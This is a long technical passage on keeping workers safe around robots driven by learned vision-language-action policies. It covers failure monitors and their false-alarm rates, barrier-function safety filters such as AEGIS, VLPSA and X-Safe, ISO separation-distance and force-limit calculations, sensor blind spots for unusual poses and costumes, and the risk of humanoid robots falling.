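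A monitor can also use only the commands that a policy sends to the motors. This works with any supplier's policy, because it doesn't need access to the neural network. Gupta compared several measures computed from these commands, in simulation, on three policies: VQ-BeT, Diffusion Policy and ACT. None of them contains a vision-language model, although Gupta calls them VLAs. The first two pushed a T-shaped block, and ACT passed a cube between two arms.

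The table gives the AUROC for predicting task failure. A direction reversal is a change of sign in the command for a joint or axis, and jerk measures how quickly the acceleration changes.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals predicted failure in all three policies, apparently because a robot that goes back and forth isn't making progress. Counting speed violations was no better than guessing for ACT, and possibly worse than guessing for Diffusion Policy. Gupta attributes this to successful runs often containing larger, more confident motions. These results show that a robot within its speed limit may be about to fail, but a limit is still worth having near people, since a slower arm does less harm when it hits someone.

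Gupta computed each measure over a whole episode, so the figures don't show how early an alarm would come. The comparison also covers only 50 to 100 simulated episodes per policy and doesn't include OpenVLA or π0.

A monitor that relies on reversals in the arm's direction could easily be wrong near people. A policy that doesn't respond to a person at all may move straight toward a can without reversing, so the alarm doesn't go off when it is most needed. A policy that correctly pulls its arm back does reverse, so in a busy workspace with several conflicts per run, pulling back correctly could raise the score. Before trusting the alarm, a team can compare reversal rates in runs with proper retreats and runs with collisions.

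### One shift with a monitor

The table compares three monitors over a hypothetical eight-hour shift in which the can-sorting robot does 480 one-minute runs, ten of which will endanger someone unless the robot stops. The first detects 76 percent of dangerous runs and raises no alarm on 76 percent of harmless ones, which is one way to get FAIL-Detect's average in simulation. The second resembles a result in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), where the best monitor for a policy called X-VLA on a block task raised no false alarms but found only 52 percent of failures. The third is the first monitor on a day when unfamiliar clothing causes it to flag 80 percent of harmless runs and, by assumption, 95 percent of dangerous ones.

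| Monitor | Dangerous runs detected | Dangerous runs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% detection, 24% false alarms | 7.6 | 2.4 | 113 |
| 52% detection, no false alarms | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 95% detection, 80% false alarms | 9.5 | 0.5 | 376 |

With the first monitor, the robot stops about every four minutes, and only one alarm in 16 is real. If a worker needs a minute to check each alarm, the robot stands still for two hours of the shift. The second monitor wouldn't bother anybody, but it misses nearly half of the dangerous runs. The third misses the fewest, but the robot gets little done, and somebody will probably turn the monitor off or raise its threshold. Mahato and Ren's rate of 3.32 warnings per run would produce about 1,600 warnings in the shift, or one every 18 seconds.

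Most alarms are false because dangerous runs are rare. If there were one dangerous run per shift instead of ten, only about one in 150 of the first monitor's alarms would be correct. The table also assumes that every detection comes early enough to prevent contact, but many benchmarks would count an alarm after contact as a detection.

The published experiments don't provide the data to fill in this table for unfamiliar people. SAFE's main tests varied the task, Gupta's varied the policy, and Mahato and Ren's varied the image. In FAIL-Detect's tests, a person pulled on the towel to disturb the robot, but the researchers didn't study how that person's body or clothing affected the alarm. A site would have to measure the false-alarm and detection rates itself. It can measure the false-alarm rate safely by having people in each outfit work beside a robot that an operator controls, while the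 policy and monitor process the images without moving the arm. Measuring the detection rate requires dangerous runs, so the site would need to use mannequins and the padded arm on a pole in place of people.

### How a safety filter limits the approach

Monitoring may react too slowly when a person walks up to the robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs in which a vision-language model checks the robot about once a second and a much faster filter corrects individual commands.

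Most of these fast filters use a control barrier function. Let *h* be the distance between the robot and the person beyond a chosen margin. With a margin of 20 centimetres and a real distance of 50, *h* is 0.3 metres. The robot is keeping its distance as long as *h* is not negative. The filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. (It has nothing to do with the false-alarm limit above.) The distance may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as the robot gets closer. At *h* = 0 it may not shrink at all.

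To see why this is enough, multiply *h* by e^(α*t*) and take the derivative:

d/d*t* ( *h* e^(α*t*) ) = e^(α*t*) ( d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ) ≥ 0

The product *h*(*t*) e^(α*t*) never decreases, so *h*(*t*) is always at least *h*(0) e^(−α*t*). If the robot starts outside the margin, this lower limit approaches zero but never reaches it, so the robot stays outside as long as the condition holds.

The condition becomes a speed limit once *h* is written in terms of speeds. If the robot moves toward the person at *v* and the person moves toward the robot at *w*, then d*h*/d*t* = −(*v* + *w*), and the condition is

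*v* ≤ α*h* − *w*

With *h* = 0.3 metres and α = 2 per second, the robot may approach a still person at up to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. If the person advances at 1.6 metres per second, the limit is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the robot must retreat at 1.0 metres per second or more. Stopping would satisfy the condition only if *h* were at least 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 metres.

If the policy's command breaks this limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't. In three dimensions, the limit applies only to motion toward or away from the person, so the arm may still slide past sideways.

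The calculation has to include the person's speed. If the filter treated the advancing person as a stationary object, it would still allow the robot to approach at 0.6 metres per second. Even if the filter recalculated continuously, *h* would reach zero after 0.16 seconds.

Sometimes no command meets the condition. In this example, that happens if the arm can't retreat at one metre per second. Even if it can, a second person standing still on the other side, 0.3 metres beyond the margin, would limit the retreat to 0.6 metres per second. The supplier has to specify what the robot does in such cases. The calculation also needs a correct value of *h*, which depends on how accurately the software measures the person's position.

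### AEGIS has to name the obstacle

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, which they describe as the first of these filters for VLA policies. AEGIS first gives a vision-language model the instruction and a camera image and prompts it to name the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and the software uses depth measurements to convert that part of the image into 3D points. It then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points and another around the gripper, and bases *h* on the distance between the two.

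AEGIS therefore has to recognise the person as the critical obstacle. If the model names a box on the table instead, the filter does not protect the worker kneeling next to it. The prompt tells the model to prefer names from a fixed list, so a site would have to make sure the list includes people. The method also discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the object's centre, to remove stray measurements. This has little effect on a milk carton, but it could well remove the points on the hand of a person reaching across the table.

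To test the filter, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tasks. It has 1,600 episodes, with the obstacle either close to the target or in the robot's path. With AEGIS, π0.5 avoided collisions in 68.9 percent of episodes, up from 17.1 percent. Its task success also rose from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, probably because the robot knocked over fewer objects that then got in its way.

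The robot still collided with something in almost a third of episodes. Hu and colleagues trace these collisions mainly to perception errors: the model named the wrong obstacle, the detector put it in the wrong place, or the software discarded too many points and modeled the obstacle as too small. Parts of the arm other than the gripper also hit things because the filter doesn't protect them.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not touch the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose both it and the gripper. The proof does not cover identification or enclosure errors, which a person in an unfamiliar pose or clothing is likely to cause. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

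### VLPSA maps occupied space

VLPSA, the filter that Wilkinson and colleagues developed, uses class-agnostic detection, which means it doesn't have to recognise a person. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras measure the space around the robot, and the software divides that space into cells and marks each one as occupied or free. A worker in a mascot suit occupies cells just as a crate would.

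The software then calculates a smooth function *h* that is zero on the surface of everything occupied and positive in the free space between. It does this by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²*h*/∂*x*² + ∂²*h*/∂*y*² + ∂²*h*/∂*z*² = *f*, with *f* negative in free space.

The barrier condition works the same way with this *h*, although *h* is not a distance in metres. The filter applies the condition to hundreds of points along the whole arm and on the object in the gripper. It also accounts for how *h* changes as obstacles move, just as the example above accounted for the person's speed.

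Wilkinson and colleagues compared VLPSA with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, using 1,600 episodes for each version. They reran AEGIS under their own rules and specified which object was the obstacle, which ruled out misidentifying it.

| Version | No collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
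| With VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |

With VLPSA, the robot had about a third as many collisions as with AEGIS but completed fewer tasks. The last row shows how much the results depend on the object in the gripper, so a robot that carries a long tool past someone's face needs a filter that accounts for the tool.

Collisions still occurred in 8.8 percent of episodes, or about 140. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute them to obstacles the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator's contact calculations that pushed the arm off course.

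SafeLIBERO makes perception easier than it would be at a site. AEGIS received the obstacle's identity in this comparison, and *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator. The obstacles in the original version are also static. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds moving ones, but the researchers deliberately made them slower than the arm, and a person can easily move faster than that.

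#### The trial with a person

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real Franka FR3 arm. A π0.5 policy, trained on 430 demonstrations without obstacles, put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The value of *h* stayed positive throughout, and the robot resumed its task once the space was clear.

Of the three filters' tests, this one is closest to the situation at a factory, but it consists of one continuous trial and has no count of contacts or near misses. The *h* in the results also comes from the filter's own map, so it could stay positive while the arm touched a hand that the sensors had missed. An independent measurement, such as motion capture or a force sensor, would be more convincing.

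The guarantee assumes that the map never shows an obstacle smaller than it is, and there are several ways in which a person could break this assumption:

- The software has to clear the target object from the map so that the robot can grasp it. It uses a recognition program, YOLO, to draw a box around the banana and the bowl. A hand that reaches into that box may disappear from the map along with the banana.
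- The software also discards measurements very close to the arm, so that the robot doesn't try to avoid itself. Wilkinson and colleagues note that this is safe as long as nothing starts out in that zone and the robot keeps its distance. A hand that does get in may be mistaken for part of the robot.
- A crouching person's back can hide their arm from every sensor.
- The map is always slightly out of date. The software updates *h* 40 times a second and the laser scanners measure at most 20 times a second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 centimetres between updates and 8 between scans.

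Even with a perfect map, a fast enough person can make the condition impossible for the arm to meet, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge.

### X-Safe needs a model of every object

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated copy of the scene, with the position and size of each object, rather than a barrier function. Before each movement, the software tries about a thousand slightly different arm positions in the copy and checks which ones collide. It then cuts away the colliding parts until it has a region around the current position that is almost entirely free of collisions. If the policy's command could take the arm out of this region, the software shortens the movement but keeps its direction. If it can't find a good region in time, it moves the arm toward the middle of the best region it has found.

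X-Safe doesn't have to classify an object as a person, but its simulated copy must include each object with the right shape. A box is easy to model, but a person bending over in a winter coat would require a new body model many times a second. Beaudin and colleagues' guarantee assumes that obstacles stay nearly still, and they leave moving obstacles such as humans to future work.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. With the settings used, the chance that more than 2 percent of a region is unsafe is at most 0.5 percent. This limit adds up over a sequence of movements, reaching 4 percent for eight. The guarantee covers only the simulated copy, so it doesn't apply to the real scene if the copy is wrong.

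Beaudin and colleagues tested X-Safe with diffusion policies, not VLA models. In simulation, the arm was in collision for 31.3 percent of time steps without X-Safe and at most 0.04 percent with it, but task success fell from 73.3 to 66.4 percent. On a real xArm7, the robot hit an added obstacle in all 25 runs without X-Safe and in none of 25 with it. Zero collisions in 25 runs is compatible with a collision rate of up to 11 percent, by the formula used earlier for conflicts.

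In another 20 runs, the software estimated the obstacle's position from a camera and treated the obstacle as 2 millimetres larger to allow for error. There were no collisions. Two millimetres may be enough for a rigid cylinder, but a loose sleeve moves much more than that when its wearer turns.

In the remaining failures, the robot did not finish the task. The policy kept pushing the arm toward the obstacle, and the software kept moving it away. Successful runs took 97 seconds on average, compared with 54 without X-Safe.

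### What the policy does after a correction

A filter changes where the arm goes, so the policy may next receive an image that its own actions would never have led to. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm higher than in nearly all the training data, after which π0.5 could behave erratically and fail to resume its task. With VLPSA, the policy sometimes kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

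Near people, this could keep an arm moving back and forth at the edge of the margin while someone works beside it. The arm may not touch them, but it stays close for longer and continues from an unusual position when they step away. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more diverse demonstrations, so that the policy can cope with more of the positions a filter leaves it in. Trials with a filter should therefore continue after the first correction until the robot has finished its task or stopped safely.

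### Testing the map separately

Unlike a VLA policy, a filter like VLPSA produces a map, so testers can check its perception without moving the arm. They can place a mannequin in each of the 64 combinations of pose and outfit from the earlier test plan, measure the distance from the parked robot to the nearest part of the body or clothing, and compare it with the distance on the map. An error is dangerous if the map overstates the distance by more than the filter's margin.

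The list should include a gloved hand beside the target object, a hand close to the arm, and a person whose body blocks one of the sensors. Dark, shiny or fluffy fabric deserves particular attention because class-agnostic detection still needs a usable measurement from the surface. Testers can then move the padded arm at a known speed to measure how far the map lags behind it.

If the map passes, the team should repeat the trials with the policy running, first with the filter on and the mannequin in reach, and log every correction. A correction shows that the policy was about to come too close, even if no collision followed. If corrections cluster around kneeling people, the developer knows to record more data with kneeling people next. The log also shows how often the site relies on a type of filter that, in all three research systems, ran on an ordinary computer with no safety-rated sensors.

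## Protection that does not depend on the policy

Factories normally use a protective stop instead of a research filter. It halts the robot when someone comes too close. Because a protective stop is a safety function, engineers specify how reliable it has to be and then verify that it meets that requirement. It needs its own sensors and computer and direct control over the motors, and no policy output should be able to cancel it.

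The stop should work even when a person's presence doesn't change the policy's commands. The 92 conflicts without a collision in HABIT couldn't rule out this failure.

To check whether the stop is independent of the policy, testers can feed the policy recorded images of an empty workspace, so that it keeps reaching for cans, and push the padded arm into the robot's path. If the robot doesn't stop in time, the site has been relying on the policy for protection.

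### The standards and their editions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for industrial robots. Several have changed since 2023, so older guides may cite the wrong one.

| Standard | Subject | Limits that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | The robot itself | Weak robots have lighter requirements |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | The complete application, including separation distance, contact limits and required reliability | Working adults only; excludes public access and the travel of robots on mobile platforms |
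| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Robots that share space with people | ISO 10218-2 has absorbed most of it |
| ISO 13855:2024 | Where to place safeguards | People aged 14 and over; excludes running, jumping and falling |
| ISO 13849-1:2023 | Reliability of safety controls | Its failure rates don't cover recognition errors |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that have to balance actively | Still a draft |

ISO (2025) moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the second part of ISO 10218, so a supplier who cites only the 2016 specification is using an older text. The 2025 robot standard refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and only that edition applies, although a newer one came out three months before the robot standard. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the newer edition is stricter in places and makes the distance calculation more complex. A buyer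 should ask which edition a supplier used to calculate a distance.

ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new text, because only a whole application can be suitable for sharing space with people. The application includes the gripper, the objects the robot handles and the program for the task. For example, ISO contrasts handling a small hot bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues. The application is harder to assess with a VLA policy, because anyone can change the task by typing a new instruction. The risk assessment has to cover everything the robot might pick up, or the site has to restrict the instructions.

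The limits on who may be present also matter for costumes, because a theme-park performer in a mascot suit is a working adult but may be followed by children.

### How much distance a stop needs

The usual method is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops early enough that a person can't reach it while it is still moving dangerously. ISO/TS 15066 gave the required distance as

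*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed toward the person. *T*ᵣ is the reaction time of the sensor and controller, *T*ₛ is the time the robot needs to stop, and *B* is the distance it covers while braking. *C* is the intrusion distance, which ISO (2024) has renamed "reaching distance". It is how far a part of the body can move past the sensor before triggering it. *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Anyone setting a real distance should use the mandatory annex on separation distance in ISO 10218-2:2025, since its details may differ.

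Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 1.0 metre per second and stops in 0.3 seconds, and the two allowances add up to 0.3 metres. With constant deceleration, the robot's average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so *B* is 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 metres.

| Part of the distance | 0.1 s reaction | 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
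| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 2.23 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance needed to stop safely, because the person and the robot both keep moving. If the stop had to wait a full second for the policy, as it might on a cheap graphics card, that distance would be about 3.5 metres.

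A slower robot needs much less space. At a quarter of the speed and with the same deceleration, it stops in 0.075 seconds and, with the faster reaction, needs 0.61 metres. The controller can therefore slow the robot as someone approaches and stop it only if they keep coming.

ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall. For someone running at 4 metres per second, the required distance would be 2.15 metres instead of 1.19. The allowance can also be much too small for someone who leans forward. If a worker's arm can extend 0.85 metres over a scanner's beam before their legs reach it, and position errors add another 0.1 metres, the required distance rises from 1.19 to 1.84 metres.

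### What each sensor can miss

The calculation assumes that the sensor detects the person. ISO 13855 defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone. A test piece is an object with a known size and surface, such as a rod. A rod can reasonably substitute for a leg if the sensor responds to any solid surface, but no rod can represent everyone a learned detector has to recognize.

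The table compares the sensors by how they work. No published trial appears to have tested them all on the same people and costumes.

| Sensor | Lying down or reaching over | Clothing material | Objects in the way | Unfamiliar outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat laser scanner | Misses anything entirely above or below its plane | Very dark cloth returns little light; mirror-like cloth can deflect the beam | Block it | No effect if a surface crosses the plane |
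| 3D camera | Can detect both if they are in view | Dark, shiny or plain fabric can leave gaps in the depth image | Block it | Little effect if the software uses only depth |
| Radar | May miss someone lying still, or fail to separate an arm from a machine | Passes through most cloth; metallic suits can reflect the signal away | Metal blocks it; thin plastic often doesn't | Little effect |
| Ultrasound | Depends on where the sensor points | Thick, soft material absorbs sound | Block it | Sloping surfaces can deflect the echo |
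| Pressure-sensitive mat | Can detect someone lying on it, but not an arm above it | No effect | No effect if the person is on the mat | No effect |
| Learned person detector | Often misses unusual poses | Reflective strips or dark clothes can defeat it | Partial views are harder to detect | Its main weakness |

The choice of sensor matters because clothing can affect each type differently. A furry mascot suit should make little difference to a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat, but it could weaken an ultrasonic echo and might make a person detector miss the wearer. A silver heat-resistant suit could leave the wearer's outline recognizable to a person detector but interfere with the laser scanner's measurements.

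A robot that relies on a flat scanner can endanger a worker even after it has stopped correctly, because the worker may move out of the scanner's plane. Suppose the plane is 30 centimetres above the floor. A mechanic walks through it, the robot stops, and the mechanic lies down to look under the table. Nothing now crosses the plane, so a robot that restarts automatically would begin to move with the mechanic beside it. The same thing can happen when a worker climbs onto a platform.

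One solution is a manual reset button placed where the operator can see the whole area and nobody inside can reach it. ISO 13855 now has rules for positioning such controls. Another solution is a second sensor that covers the space near the floor.

A second sensor is most useful if it fails under different conditions from the first. Two scanners at the same height would both miss the mechanic, but a scanner and a mat probably wouldn't both miss. ISO 13855 lists laser scanners, stereo cameras and mats among its examples of safeguards. It doesn't list radar, ultrasound or learned person detectors, so a supplier who relies on one of those has to justify the choice more fully.

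### Stopping for anything that enters

Like VLPSA, a protective stop can use class-agnostic detection, so that it responds to anything in the protected space, even something that doesn't look like a person. A worker in a cleanroom suit, a worker in a winter coat and a stack of boxes would all trigger the stop.

The drawback is that carts, cartons and other robots also trigger stops. If 40 of them enter the protected space every hour and each stops the robot for 15 seconds, the robot stands still for ten minutes of every hour even if no person comes near. Steam, dust or a hanging cable can cause more stops. Supervisors may eventually shrink the protected area or switch it off, which would be far worse than the lost time.

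A site can prevent many of these stops without recognizing anyone. It can send carts along another route, remove fixed furniture from the map, and have the robot slow down before it stops. The robot can also resume automatically after a brief intrusion, if the sensors cover the whole space and confirm that it is empty.

A learned detector is much safer if it can only add protection. It can slow the robot earlier when it recognizes a person, but it shouldn't be able to cancel a stop triggered by an unidentified object. A program that recognizes carts and tells the robot to ignore them, for example, could mistake a worker in a grey coverall, bent over a cart, for part of the cart. If a detector that can only add protection misses someone in a costume, the robot doesn't slow down early but still stops.

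Agility appears to have taken a different approach. A company representative told McKinsey in an interview that a humanoid must first recognize that it has met a human and "not a stone pillar", and then respond. A buyer should ask what the robot does when it detects something large and moving that it can't classify.

### Force limits and the position of the head

Some tasks require contact, such as handing over a tool. For these, ISO 10218-2 includes power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot may press or strike. Light arms, soft covers and joints that detect resistance can help the robot stay within those limits. This protection doesn't depend on the person's appearance, so it also works for people in costumes.

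The force limit depends on the body part and on whether the robot traps it (quasi-static contact) or strikes it when it can move away (transient contact). For quasi-static contact, ISO/TS 15066 allowed up to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. For transient contact, it allowed twice as much force on the hand but gave no allowance for the face or skull. The 2025 standard lists contact limits in an annex of guidance, and engineers should take the current values from there.

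A worker at the can-sorting table who crouches to pick up a bottle and gets up again moves their head through the space at table height. The engineer who did the risk assessment may have assumed that only hands and forearms reach that height, which is true as long as everyone stands.

The same blow is also harder on a head than on a hand, because a head is heavier and moves away more slowly. Treat the contact as two masses colliding through a spring. If *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *v* the robot's speed, the energy of the collision compresses the spring until

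½*μv*² = *F*²/2*k*, so *F* = *v*√(*μk*)

Here *μ* is the reduced mass, 1 / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂), where *m*₁ is the mass of the body part and *m*₂ the moving mass of the arm. Suppose the arm's moving mass is 10 kilograms, a hand has a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a head 4.4, and both the hand and the face have a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm strikes the hand with a force of 103 newtons and the face with 239. Even to keep the force on the face to 65 newtons, the arm would have to slow to 14 centimetres per second.

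The site therefore has to apply the limits for the head wherever a crouching person's head could go, or keep heads out of that space with a guard or a separate stop. A welding mask or a mascot's padded head might soften a blow, but the next person may be bareheaded. Force limits also don't make a knife in the gripper safe or prevent a sleeve from getting caught.

### What a failure rate covers

ISO 13849-1 divides safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e, by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level b allows between 3 and 10 dangerous failures per million hours, and level d between 0.1 and 1. IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software, says that ISO 10218-1 now has a class for very weak robots, which usually need only level b. Most industrial robots are in the other class, which has higher requirements. Automation World's *Agility Robotics'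 Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that an earlier version of the Digit robot had a safety controller that meets level d.

A rate of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years of continuous operation) covers only equipment faults, such as a stuck relay or a broken wire. If a working detector doesn't recognize someone in a mascot suit, the miss doesn't count toward the rate, because no part has failed.

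Suppose a performer in a mascot suit approaches the robot twice an hour, and a learned detector misses the suit in 5 percent of approaches. On average, the performer is then unprotected in one approach every ten hours, which is 100,000 times as often as a hardware failure that occurs once per million hours. Better relays and a second processor running the same detector wouldn't change the rate of missed detections.

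NVIDIA's product brief for IGX Thor, a computer for robots, describes an independent microcontroller that monitors faults and triggers a safety response. This protects against computer faults, but it wouldn't necessarily react if a working computer failed to detect a person. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault.

A buyer therefore needs to know both how often the equipment fails and what share of people the sensor misses, broken down by pose and clothing. Only tests like those described earlier can measure that share.

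### Robots that can fall when they stop

A fixed robot arm usually has brakes that hold it still when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot has to move its joints constantly to keep its balance. A humanoid that loses power can "fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal in a report carried by Mint.

The separation formula doesn't account for a robot falling over, and ISO 13855 excludes the risk of machines falling under gravity. Digit 5 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms. A person standing 1.19 metres away, the safe distance in the example above, could be hit if it topples toward them. Someone kneeling or lying there has little chance of getting out of the way.

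Digit has a partial solution, a Category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, and then the power goes off. This can't help if the battery or the balance controller has failed.

Some manufacturers try to make falls less likely or less harmful. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which makes its robots hard to tip over. Neura Robotics' founder told the Journal that its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Collapsing this way would keep it from hitting a person standing nearby, but it could still land on someone lying at its feet.

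#### Learning when an upright stop is possible

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to bring a Unitree G1, a fairly small humanoid, to a standing stop. Two other networks estimate from the robot's joints and body motion whether it can still stop upright. One outputs the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other outputs a danger value that depends on height, tilt and speed. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favorable for five control steps in a row (a tenth of a second). Otherwise it switches its motors to damping, which slows the joints while the robot goes down.

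In 179,650 simulated trials that started from human movements absent from its training, the robot stopped successfully 96.4 percent of the time and fell in about one stop in 28. At speeds below 2 metres per second, the success rate stayed above 94 percent, but stopping became much harder between 2 and 3 metres per second.

The decision to attempt a stop was less reliable with unfamiliar movements. In conditions like those in training, the software wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure, or 3.89 percent. On the human movements, a classifier that combined the two estimates wrongly approved 18.5 percent of failures. In the familiar conditions, the cautious setting also rejected 1,491 of 15,364 stops that would have succeeded, so the robot would have gone down needlessly in almost one in ten of those cases.

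On a real G1, 5 of 90 attempts at the three easiest motions failed, as did 28 of 30 at the hardest. The researchers hadn't recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the estimates themselves, which makes the hardware check less independent than it looks. The networks receive no camera images, so they can't steer a fall away from someone behind the robot.

Learned stopping could still reduce the number of falls, but a stop with this failure rate can't be the only protection for a person within falling distance.

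#### Digit 5 kneels

Agility Robotics' Digit 5 moves aside or stands still for someone at a distance and can sit down if they come very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. It can also slow down or switch off its motors, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

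Kneeling makes sense because a robot close to the floor has less far to fall when its motors switch off. But kneeling takes time, and Agility doesn't appear to have published how long. If it takes 2 seconds and the sensors need another 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.4 metres before the robot is down. With the same 0.3 metres of allowances, the robot would have to start kneeling when the person is about 3.7 metres away, even if it stopped walking at once. Around a blind corner, the person may be much closer than that when the robot first detects them.

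When the robot lowers its body, it can also endanger someone already on the floor. A worker kneeling next to the robot, or lying under a shelf with their legs in the aisle, is in the space it moves into. Tests should therefore include a mannequin lying in front of the robot and another behind it, each in several outfits.

Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says the robot's response also varies with "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". TecnoAndroid reports that he described the sensors only as a few different types of vision-based sensor. An unfamiliar outline could conceivably lead to the wrong response or to none.

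#### A standard expected in 2028

ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively, defined in ISO's summary as those that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft covers workplaces closed to the public, and a second part will cover complete applications. As of June 2026 the draft was at the committee stage, and Mint reports that publication is expected in mid-2028.

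Until then, the other standards leave a gap. ISO 10218-2 excludes the travel of robots on mobile platforms, and a separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots excludes robots that balance actively. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. A supplier can apply parts of the existing standards to a humanoid, but should explain which parts it applied and how it dealt with falls.

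### The case for context-aware safety

Robot companies argue that stopping whenever something comes close is too crude for humanoids. According to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia Is Tackling a Hidden Problem in Humanoid Robots*, they say frequent stops make robots inefficient in shared spaces, and a robot that halts at the first sign of contact can't pass someone a tool or help them guide a heavy object. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* also says that humanoids can't avoid all contact if they are to hand things to people.

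Fences also take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg, according to Claims Journal, that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

The companies' alternative is context-aware safety, in which the robot's response depends on who or what is nearby and what they are doing. NVIDIA's version, Halos for Robotics, combines IGX Thor with an operating system, safety applications and independent inspection, according to the company's *Robotics Safety*. "Inside-Out" applications use the robot's own sensors, and "Outside-In" ones add cameras fixed to the building. A forklift, for example, could use warehouse cameras to check around a corner before turning.

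Quartz (2026) reports that Agility is the first company to build parts of Halos into a humanoid, with its own human-detection system running on IGX Thor. The core software was in early access when All About Circuits described the launch, and the design for fixed cameras is open source. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility also works with FORT Robotics, which supplies a pendant that lets a manager stop the robot immediately. A manager can recognize a colleague in a mascot suit, but the pendant only helps if the manager is watching and presses the button in time.

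For people in unusual poses, fixed cameras are probably the best part of the proposal. A ceiling camera can have a clear view of a worker lying behind a pallet whom the robot's own sensors can't detect. The robot should slow down or stop if it loses the camera connection, since otherwise a network fault would remove the protection without anyone noticing.

The claim that AI must replace the older methods is weaker. NVIDIA writes that traditional safety "can not work anymore" in less structured spaces and that "AI-driven safety is the key". NVIDIA sells the chips and software for that approach, and the argument about efficiency doesn't show that it protects people better. A system that adjusts its response to a person must first recognize the person, and an unfamiliar pose or costume can prevent that.

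According to Business Report, Halos is supposed to provide redundancy, so that if one system misreads a situation, another can intervene. That works well if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 percent of people in coveralls. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25 percent of these people. But if their errors overlap as much as those of the separately trained networks in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment (75.5 percent), both would miss 3.8 percent, so the second detector would add little. A laser scanner that measures distance would be a better second system.

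The safety system also needs to stay separate from the policy, even when they share information. Amit Goel, who leads NVIDIA's work on robotics and edge AI, told the Journal that the "safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Sharing information can help the robot slow down early instead of stopping abruptly. But if the safety system can reclassify a crouching worker as a box because the policy did, one error disables both.

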